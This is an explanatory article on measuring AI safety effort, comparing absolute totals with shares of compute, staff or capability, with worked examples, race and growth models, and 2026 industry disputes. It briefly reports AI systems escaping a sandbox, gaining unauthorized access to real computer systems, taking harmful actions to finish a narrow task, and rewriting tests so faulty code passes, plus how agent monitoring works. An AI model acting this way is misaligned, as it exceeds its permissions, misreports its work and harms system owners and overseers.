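# Absolute and capability-relative measures of AI safety effort

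## What counts as safety effort, and two ways to measure it

AI safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and testing that companies, governments and research groups devote to making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. An absolute measure counts the effort itself, such as the number of researchers or dollars. A relative measure divides that effort by something that is growing, such as a company's whole research budget or the number of people who use its products. The two measures can move in opposite directions at the same company over the same years.

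Most of the debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, using many thousands of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. They then train it further on tasks, rewarding good results, and sell access to it. Increasingly, they also sell and use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.

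All of this runs on compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research is work mainly aimed at making AI systems able to do more, such as training a stronger model or trying out a better training method. A chip does one of these jobs at a time, so at any given moment extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. OpenAI made that kind of exchange in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain a model while it runs.

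### What safety work consists of

Alignment research aims to make an AI system act as people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests. The model could fix the program or rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Alignment researchers look for training methods that reliably lead the model to fix the program, and for ways to detect when it rewrites the tests instead. To do this, some of them study how large language models work internally, which is the mission of Anthropic's Interpretability team.

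Dangerous-capability testing looks for the most harmful things a model could do. Testers might give a model a practice computer network and see whether it can break in. They often switch off its protections first, because a refusal would hide what it is able to do. The tests themselves carry some danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models running without their cyber safeguards reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

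Safeguards are protections that a developer puts around a model in use, such as a filter that spots a request for help with a biological weapon and blocks the answer.

Monitoring means watching what AI systems do while they work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A second system reviews the agents' activity separately. About 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

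Security protects models and the methods behind them from theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has therefore set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

These kinds of work overlap. Anthropic attributed its testing incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The overlap with capability research matters more for measurement. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may prevent harm, but it also makes a better product, so someone has to decide whether to count it as safety or capability work. When Anthropic reports how it divides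 its compute, it counts work that advances both aims equally as capability work, which lowers its safety figure. A company with the opposite rule would report a higher figure for the same work.

### Money, staff, compute and testing

Money is the broadest of the four counts because it pays for the other three. But the same budget buys more compute when chips get cheaper and fewer researchers when salaries rise.

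A staff count is easier to picture, but it depends on whom the counter includes. An engineer who spends one day a week on safeguards could count as one employee, a fifth of one or none. A company can also increase its safety staff without increasing its total payroll, by transferring employees from other teams. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and by Mathur's account it is now moving more than 100 others.

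Measuring compute captures safety effort that a headcount misses. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and that overhead could grow a great deal without a single new hire. But Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, so a compute figure would barely reflect the work of a group of theorists.

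Testing can be measured by the hours testers spend with a model, the number of tasks they set it, or the number of times they run each task. Testing uses money, staff and compute, so adding it to the counts of those three would count the same work more than once. A separate count is still useful because testing is done on a particular model before a particular release, whereas a budget covers a whole company for a year.

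All four are counts of the effort a developer puts in, which does not guarantee safety. Anthropic had filters against bioweapon requests, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows how a gap in one channel left them inactive. The company later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low". More testing does not guarantee safety either, because tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant problem remains, as Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

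### Absolute and relative measures

An absolute measure is the total amount of safety effort, such as 200 researchers or $100 million a year. A relative measure divides safety effort by another quantity that is growing, called the denominator. A common relative measure is the safety share, which is safety effort as a percentage of all research and development resources of the same kind. For example, it could be the percentage of research staff who work on safety, or the percentage of research compute used for safety.

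Call safety effort $E$ and the denominator $D$. The absolute measure is $E$ and the relative measure is $E/D$. If effort grows by a fraction $g$ each year and the denominator by a fraction $h$, then after $t$ years the ratio stands at

$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^t$$

of its starting value. This falls whenever $h$ is larger than $g$, however fast effort is growing.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research, including $100 million on safety. Its safety spending grows 40 percent a year, which is fast for almost any industry, while its total research spending grows 80 percent a year.

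| Year | Safety effort | Total research spending | Safety share | Share compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10.0% | 100% |
| 1 | $140 million | $1,800 million | 7.8% | 78% |
| 2 | $196 million | $3,240 million | 6.0% | 60% |
| 3 | $274 million | $5,832 million | 4.7% | 47% |

After three years, safety effort has grown to 2.7 times its starting level and total spending to 5.8 times. The ratio has therefore dropped to 47 percent of its original value, even though the company has cut nothing. To hold the share at 10 percent, it would have needed to spend $583 million on safety in the third year, more than double what it spent.

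A ratio can also improve while effort shrinks. Suppose that instead of growing, the company cuts total research spending to $800 million and safety spending to $90 million. The safety share rises from 10 percent to just over 11 percent, but safety has $10 million less to work with.

The result also depends on the denominator. If the growing company in the table gains 30 percent more customers each year, its safety spending per customer rises by 25 percent over three years, while safety's share of research spending falls by slightly more than half. Two people could therefore measure safety effort "relative to growth" from the same accounts and reach opposite conclusions.

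Gan's paper models a frontier developer that initially uses half of its compute for capability research, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute (5 parts in 55), and the developer could publicize either number. Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so safety compute also doubles in that time even if its share stays at 5 percent.

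A pledge stated as a percentage can still be an absolute commitment. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the percentage applied only to compute secured by then, the promise was for a fixed amount. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If its compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the original stock would be only about 2 percent of the stock two years later. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. This is a relative measure, because the required amount rises with the budget.

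### The dispute over competition

This bears on the common claim that competition lowers AI safety standards. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each company has a reason to test less than it would without competitors. Governments face similar pressure when they fear that a rival state will get powerful AI first. This is usually called a race to the bottom.

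Insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and says the labs will have to earn a profit on it. But Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told her that people can work out how to scale the models safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that a developer with visibly responsible practices can get its competitors to improve theirs, because recruits and customers start asking them for the same.

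Data like those in the table above can support either side. The invented company's defenders can correctly say that it spends 2.7 times as much on safety as it did three years ago, and conclude that competition has not squeezed safety out. Its critics can say, also correctly, that safety's share of research spending has fallen by more than half over the same period.

Real exchanges go much the same way. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* compared an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four leading labs with the labs' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI answered that it had large and growing teams working on safety. Some of the labs disputed the estimate, but OpenAI's reply could be true even if the estimate were exactly right. According to an earlier Semafor article, *Despite the AI safety hype, a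 new study finds little research*, Georgetown University researchers found that the number of AI safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, and that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research.

The critics in these exchanges claim that competition lowers safety standards, but a single figure such as 2 percent could be the lowest share on record or the highest. Showing a decline requires measuring the same ratio at two dates by the same method. Even then, competition might not be the cause. A developer with no rivals would also have a falling safety share if it bought chips for capability research faster than it hired safety researchers.

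The word "standards" is ambiguous too. If a standard is a list of things that every developer must do before a release, a company can meet it in full while its safety share falls. Amodei has lately argued for a more demanding standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow the growth of capability so that prevention can keep up. Two months later he called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That is a relative standard with capability as its denominator, and a developer could fail it in a year when its safety budget doubled.

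Outsiders have had little data for calculating such ratios. The labs declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she relied on an estimate from public profiles and websites. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of each lab's publications into safety, capabilities and other, then tracks the safety share over time. This shows a trend, but only in the research that labs choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by proposing that developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute. The company began by disclosing its own safety share for a single week in July 2026, so a second measurement by the same method would be needed to show whether that share is rising or falling.

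## The argument that safety effort can grow and still fall behind

Critics of AI companies seldom write out in full the argument that safety effort is falling behind. A complete version has four steps:

1. Safety effort has grown more slowly than some quantity X, such as research spending, capability or the number of users.
2. The effort needed to keep AI systems equally safe grows at least as fast as X.
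3. So the margin of safety has narrowed.
4. So standards have fallen, and competition is the cause.

Write $E$ for safety effort, as before, and $N$ for the effort needed, and take the margin of safety to be $E/N$. Then

$$\frac{E}{N} = \frac{E/X}{N/X}$$

The third step follows from the first two, because the margin must fall if $E/X$ falls while $N/X$ holds steady or rises. But X must be the same quantity in both ratios. A critic who shows that a company's safety staff grew more slowly than its total staff must then argue that the need for safety work grows at least as fast as total staff, which includes salespeople. Capability is a more plausible choice for X, though whether need grows in step with it is far from settled.

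The claim about standards and competition is about what companies decided and why. It does not follow from the rest of the argument and needs separate evidence.

### Who makes the argument and who answers it

Parmy Olson made the first and last parts of the argument in her March 2026 Mint column. She described investment in safety jobs as "looking like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful, and found this unsurprising in a "global arms race". She wrote that, whatever the companies say about themselves, "the real measure comes from where they put their money". But her staff count covered only one date, so it could not show a decline.

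Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills in September 2026 that he did not believe AI could be scaled safely, and that employees who work on scaling "are doing something wrong". David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson puts much of the blame on culture, and a company could double its safety budget without changing its culture.

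Some governments assume that the need for safety research grows with AI capability. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organized to drive investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with advancing capabilities. Anthropic has come close to acknowledging that safety work could fall behind. In an October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public, it warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies have to disclose potential risks in such filings, so the warning is about something that could happen and isn't evidence that it has.

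Developers usually answer that the critics have miscounted. Anthropic told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that her figure of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the real number. Google DeepMind said that people across the company contributed to safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in September 2026 that AI companies would pace development safely without outside pressure, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators.

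### When a ratio falls

A company's safety share falls whenever its total budget grows faster than its safety spending. One way to spot this is to look only at the new money and check whether safety gets a smaller share of it than of the existing budget. Of the $800 million that the invented company added in its first year of growth, $40 million, or 5 percent, went to safety. To hold its share at 10 percent, it would have needed to give safety $80 million.

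Some denominators in this industry grow so fast that safety effort could hardly keep up. Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fourteenfold in a year, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A company growing at that rate could increase its safety spending tenfold and still spend about a quarter less on safety per dollar of revenue. Revenue is a poor choice for X, though, since a company can raise its prices without making its models more dangerous.

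Gan models an 18-month "takeoff period" from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. Total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period. If safety compute doubled every year instead, it would grow about 2.8 times, and its share of the total would fall from 5 percent to 1.8 percent.

Small numbers distort growth rates in the opposite direction. When a two-person safety team grows to six while the company doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 employees, the safety share rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The company can truthfully advertise a rising ratio even though only six of its employees work on safety.

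### Safety work outside safety teams

The reply Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Olson is an objection to the first step, because it implies that outsiders have undercounted safety effort. For example, an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team, so a search for safety staff may miss her.

Undercounting safety effort makes the ratio too low, but a steady ratio appears to fall only if the missed share of the effort is growing. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 100 in safety teams, plus the equivalent of 50 more spread through other teams. Two years later it employs 3,000, with 150 in safety teams and the equivalent of 300 elsewhere. A count of only the safety teams would show the share falling from 10 percent to 5 percent, although the true share was 15 percent in both years. A company that deliberately moved safety work into its product teams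 would therefore look the same from outside as one that neglected safety.

The companies could settle the matter with their staff records, but when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson, the Mint columnist, that her numbers were too low, they again declined to give her better ones. Glass.ai, the London business intelligence firm that made the count for her, had tried to be generous by including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who take part in bug bounties, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. For safety staff to make up even 10 percent of the four labs' workforce, they would have to number about 1,100, three times as many as Glass.ai found. An undercount that large is possible, but it would be surprising given how broadly the firm counted.

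Spreading safety work through every team also makes overcounting easier. If product engineers do some safety work, safety researchers presumably do some work that improves the product. Gan points out that regulators can detect compute and cloud providers can see whether it is being used to train a model or serve customers, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research.

A company can partly solve this problem by publishing its counting rule and keeping it the same. Under Anthropic's rule for dual-purpose work, safety made up about 6 percent of research compute in its sample week, The Indian Express reports. A figure like that can show a trend even if it is too low, as long as the proportion of dual-purpose work stays about the same.

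### Effort to spare at the start

If safety effort has grown more slowly than the need for it, the margin between them has narrowed, but it may have been wide to begin with. Early language models wrote clumsy text and could do little on their own, so their developers may have done more safety work than those systems required.

If effort starts at $m_0$ times what is needed, and effort and need grow by fractions $g$ and $h$ a year, effort falls short of need after

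$$t = \frac{\ln m_0}{\ln\left(\frac{1+h}{1+g}\right)}$$

years. Let effort grow 40 percent a year and need 80 percent. A developer that starts with twice the effort it needs will run out of slack after about two years and nine months. Starting with three times the effort buys it about four years and four months. All through that time its ratio falls by 22 percent a year, and all through that time it is doing enough.

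Past safety work also stays useful, but a yearly ratio doesn't count it. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows with research and reduces every later danger. The invented company from earlier spent $710 million on safety over the four years in its table. If what it learned in the first year still applies in the fourth, it is better protected than its final-year share of 4.7 percent suggests.

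Gan finds that the best available plan can include a falling ratio of safety compute to customer compute. In the model, a regulator wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, but can take only a limited amount of service away from customers. If the safety compute comes from customers, the regulator does best to devote a lot of compute to safety early, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker. The ratio therefore falls over time, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. In a scenario where development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this plan cuts the chance to 51 percent. Both percentages come from Gan's assumptions about risk, so only the comparison between them is informative.

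Other economists' models suggest the opposite. Gan cites work by Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which a society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer. Gan explains the difference partly by noting that in the newer model the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued, the case for spending early would be weaker.

A developer can use this as a defense only if it had the early surplus. Gan's plan adds safety compute on top of the 5 percent the lab already used, then lets the ratio decline from that higher level. A lab that started at 5 percent and drifted down never had that surplus. Safety knowledge from earlier systems can also stop applying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that researchers who study weaker systems often struggle to tell whether their results carry over to stronger ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,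 is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) For example, methods for making a chatbot polite may help little with an agent that can break into a computer network.

Reports from inside the companies are better evidence on whether any slack remains. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. These are employees' accounts and one executive's opinion, and neither measures how much slack remains, but they suggest that the companies do not have much safety effort to spare.

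### Scarce people, a booming market or competition

A company's safety ratio can also fall without anyone there lowering a standard, most simply when the company expands its sales operation. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles over a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Job postings show whom a company is trying to hire, which may differ from whom it employs, but the shift toward sales is clear enough.

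A hypothetical company of 1,000 people has 100 in safety and 170 in sales. It hires 800 more salespeople and 50 more safety staff. Safety falls from 10 percent of the workforce to 8.1 percent, even though nobody has become less careful. As a share of staff outside sales, it rises from 12 percent to 17 percent.

Qualified people may also be scarce. Suppose 500 people in the world can do a certain kind of alignment research, and another 150 learn to do it each year. Employers cannot expand that workforce by more than 30 percent in a year, however much they pay, but they can buy three times as many chips in the same year if the factories keep up.

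But companies have some control over how scarce safety researchers are. They can train more of them, or move engineers over from other work, as Anthropic has done. They can also slow the growth of capabilities. For example, a developer that cannot find enough safety researchers could train its next model later. If it doesn't wait because a rival would overtake it, safety effort falls behind because of competition as well as scarcity.

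That is the best argument that competition is the cause, and game theory makes it precise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two players who can each race to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by racing, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

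The two philosophers attribute this picture to people who favor racing, and they reject it. They think racing adds so much risk that it is in nobody's interest, and they doubt an AGI race between countries has begun. Following earlier authors, they assume that racing involves "a willingness to sacrifice some amount of safety in exchange for competitive advantages". This assumption is a reason to expect competition to lower safety, but someone would still have to measure whether it has.

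Anthropic itself has provided some evidence. When it published its figures on oversight, compute and AI-led research, it said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It did not say in which direction or by how much, but the remark implies that at least some of the figures depend on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

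A company's written rules are more direct evidence that its standards have fallen than any ratio is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models grow more capable. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, wrote that the policy's third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but a company that drops a promise to stop has relaxed a standard, however much it spends on safety.

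In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz prints, Amodei mostly lists safety measures that hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser ones. Amodei calls this strategy of leading rivals by example a "race to the top". OpenAI has made a sacrifice too. Exame reports that it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, although it released two successors in November.

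These delays are evidence against the claim that competition has worn away safety standards, since companies under intense pressure still held products back. They do not show that the standards were high enough. Amodei also says that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. A company with no lead would have fallen behind its rivals by waiting, so the Mythos delay may partly show that it is easier to delay a release for safety when a company is ahead.

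Competition for scarce researchers can raise safety standards, because they can choose their employer. After Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that Altman had given the board misleading information about safety, Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit. The effect would be strongest in work that depends on a few people who are hard to replace, and weakest on compute, because a company keeps its compute when researchers resign.

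### When a high share buys nothing

Some safety work has a minimum cost, and spending less than that achieves nothing useful. A high share of a small budget can therefore be too little. People who distrust total spending as a measure can miss this and treat a high share as proof of a serious safety effort.

A company that wants someone on duty at all hours to deal with alarms about its AI agents must cover 168 hours a week. That takes more than four full-time people, or five with holidays and illness. A company of ten that puts 30 percent of its staff on safety has three people and cannot fill the post. A company of 5,000 with only 0.1 percent of its staff on safety has five people and can fill it, though it would rank far below the small company by safety share.

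If a piece of safety work costs at least $F$, a company with budget $B$ must spend at least $F/B$ of its budget to do it. Suppose a realistic test of whether a model can break into computer networks costs $5 million. A company with a budget of $10 million would have to spend half of it on the test, while a company with a budget of $1 billion would spend 0.5%.

Gan's model has no such minimum. Safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, regardless of the amount. Other things equal, a 5 percent share produces as much learning per month at the start of the takeoff period as at the end, when it represents eight times as much compute. That makes sense if research on stronger systems needs proportionally more compute, but less so for a practice network that costs the same to build no matter who tests on it.

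Small organizations can avoid paying the full minimum cost themselves by using methods that larger labs publish, or by hiring an outside evaluator that builds one practice network and tests several companies' models on it. Some theoretical work needs little more than a few good researchers. The minimum may also rise as agents become more capable. Five people can cover the alarm post as long as one person at a time can keep up with the alarms and understand what the agents were doing. If more capable agents set off more alarms, or do things that take a specialist a day to work out, the company will need a bigger team to do the same job.

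## Whether more capable systems need more safety effort

A falling ratio of safety effort to capability is harmless if stronger systems need no more safety work than weaker ones. If they need a lot more, even a steady ratio is too low. Economists often write this kind of relationship as a power function:

$$h = \frac{A\,C^{\alpha}}{E^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is hazard, the chance of serious harm per year with safeguards in place. $C$ is capability, $E$ is safety effort, and $A$ covers everything else that affects the hazard, such as the number of people who want to misuse the system.

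The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. So hazard rises by $\alpha$ percent when capability rises by 1 percent, and falls by $\beta$ percent when effort rises by 1 percent. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the effort halves the hazard. If $\beta$ is ½, doubling the effort cuts the hazard by only 29 percent, and halving the hazard takes four times the effort.

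As long as $A$ does not change, each doubling of capability requires $\alpha/\beta$ doublings of effort to keep hazard constant. If $\alpha$ is 0, capability has no effect on hazard, and the total amount of effort is the right measure. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, hazard depends only on the ratio of effort to capability, so that ratio is the right measure. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, hazard rises with capability even when the ratio stays the same.

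Suppose that hazard starts at 1 percent a year, that $\beta$ is 1, and that capability then quadruples.

| Value of α | Hazard if effort doubles | Hazard if effort quadruples | Effort needed to keep hazard at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.25% | No increase |
| ½ | 1% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 4 times |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 16 times |

If effort doubles while capability quadruples, the ratio of effort to capability halves for every value of $\alpha$. But hazard halves if $\alpha$ is 0, stays the same if $\alpha$ is ½, doubles if $\alpha$ is 1 and rises eightfold if $\alpha$ is 2.

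The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for AI. The harms that worry people most are rare or have never happened, so there is little data on them. Capability and effort have also risen together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Economists have rough numbers for research productivity, but there is no equivalent figure for hazard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared.

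Someone choosing between measures needs only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, which might be easier to find than $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. If incidents of a certain kind stay equally frequent while capability quadruples and effort doubles, $\alpha/\beta$ is ½ for that kind of incident. But this works only if $A$ has stayed the same, and $A$ depends on the company's user base, which is rarely constant.

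The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose one analyst scores a model at 10 and its successor at 20, while another squares the scores and reports 100 and 400. Capability doubles on the first scale but quadruples on the second, so the second analyst will calculate an $\alpha$ half as large from the same rise in hazard. The plain ratio could therefore be the right measure on only one of these scales.

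Hazard may not follow a power function. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the risk of human extinction as the economy grows, uses two functions that eventually rise more slowly. In one, hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If AI hazard depended on capability in the same way, raising capability from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would only double the hazard, and with $\beta$ at 1, doubling safety effort would offset the increase. Under the power function with $\alpha$ also at 1, the same rise in capability would require a thousand times the effort. In the other function, hazard never exceeds a fixed limit, so the effort needed eventually levels off.

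### Races between developers

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster depends only on the winner's level of care.

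In that model, a skilled team and an unskilled one are equally safe if they are equally careful, so $\alpha$ is effectively 0. Competition still makes disaster more likely, because teams take less care to win. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. However, later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very intense race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

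Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow danger to rise with capability. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with the hazard formula, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

$$s = \frac{k\,X_s^{a}}{p^{\theta}}, \qquad p = m\,X_p^{b}$$

where $X_s$ is safety compute, $X_p$ is performance compute, $p$ is performance, and $k$ and $m$ are constants. If $s$ is 99, the odds are 99 to 1, which is a 1 percent chance of disaster. The exponent $\theta$ is the "safety tax": the higher it is, the more a gain in performance costs in safety. Turned upside down, the first equation gives the odds of disaster in the same form as the hazard formula, with $\theta$ in the place of $\alpha$ and $a$ in the place of $\beta$.

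In their main illustration, $a$ and $b$ are both ½, so safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. Suppose $\theta$ is 1.5 and a developer quadruples both its safety compute and its performance compute. Its performance doubles, but its odds of avoiding disaster drop from 99 to 1 to about 70 to 1, which raises the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. The risk rises even though safety compute quadrupled and its share of the total stayed the same. To stay at 99 to 1, the developer would have needed eight times its original safety compute.

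The developers in this model also respond to each other. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster harms everyone. Jensen and colleagues calculated the choices that no developer would want to change, given what its rivals do. With two identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if $\theta$ is greater than $a/b$, and less likely if it is smaller. In the illustration, the dividing line is $\theta = 1$. So whether cheaper compute is good for safety depends on the same unmeasured exponents as the choice between measuring safety effort as a total or as a ratio.

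A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the developer can outspend its rivals on performance and still spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm by encouraging the developer to compete harder without giving it a lead its rivals can't close. Amodei says Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals when it delayed its Mythos models.

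*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market, because beyond a critical size firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

### Rich societies and dangerous technology

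Growth economists have asked a similar question about whole societies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two models, by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and technology that keeps people safe. As people get richer, they value another meal out less and another year of life more. A rich enough society therefore moves its inventors towards safety and accepts slower growth.

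Jones's model has lifesaving goods that protect individuals. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies the idea to dangers that people create for everyone, such as nuclear war or runaway AI. In his model hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety:

$$\text{hazard} = \delta\,\frac{C^{\varepsilon}}{H^{\beta}}$$

This is the hazard formula again, with consumption for $C$, safety goods for $H$, and $\varepsilon$ doing the work of $\alpha$.

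Aschenbrenner first supposes that society always puts the same fraction of its workers and scientists into safety. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, hazard falls towards zero as the economy grows. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, hazard rises without limit. Hazard settles at a constant level only if the two are exactly equal, which he calls a "knife-edge" case. He notes that earlier economists implicitly assumed this case when they treated a fixed percentage of consumption as the permanent price of averting a catastrophe. Anyone who reads a constant safety share as proof of constant safety makes the same assumption.

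Even a small gap between the exponents can make hazard rise. Aschenbrenner uses illustrative values of 0.4 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.3 for $\beta$. With a fixed safety share and an economy growing 2 percent a year, hazard would then rise 0.2 percent a year and take about 350 years to double. If consumption and safety both grew eightfold in 18 months, as total compute does in Gan's takeoff model, hazard would rise 23 percent in that time.

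Aschenbrenner thinks $\varepsilon$ is probably larger than $\beta$. Technological dangers seem to have grown over the past century, while the share of output spent on reducing them has probably risen from almost nothing. If danger grew even though the safety share did not fall, consumption must increase danger more strongly than safety spending reduces it. The reasoning is sound if the facts are right, but he admits that he could not find good data on safety spending, and his evidence that danger has grown is mostly judgment. The argument also groups nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases together, and the exponents for AI could be quite different.

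In Aschenbrenner's model, society can still bring hazard down by increasing the safety share. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, they shift more and more workers and scientists into safety, and hazard rises for a while before it falls. If danger grows too fast with scale, hazard keeps rising even with nearly everyone working on safety. Using a low but plausible estimate of how productive research is, he finds that an $\varepsilon$ of ¾ and a $\beta$ just below ½ would be enough to cause this continued rise.

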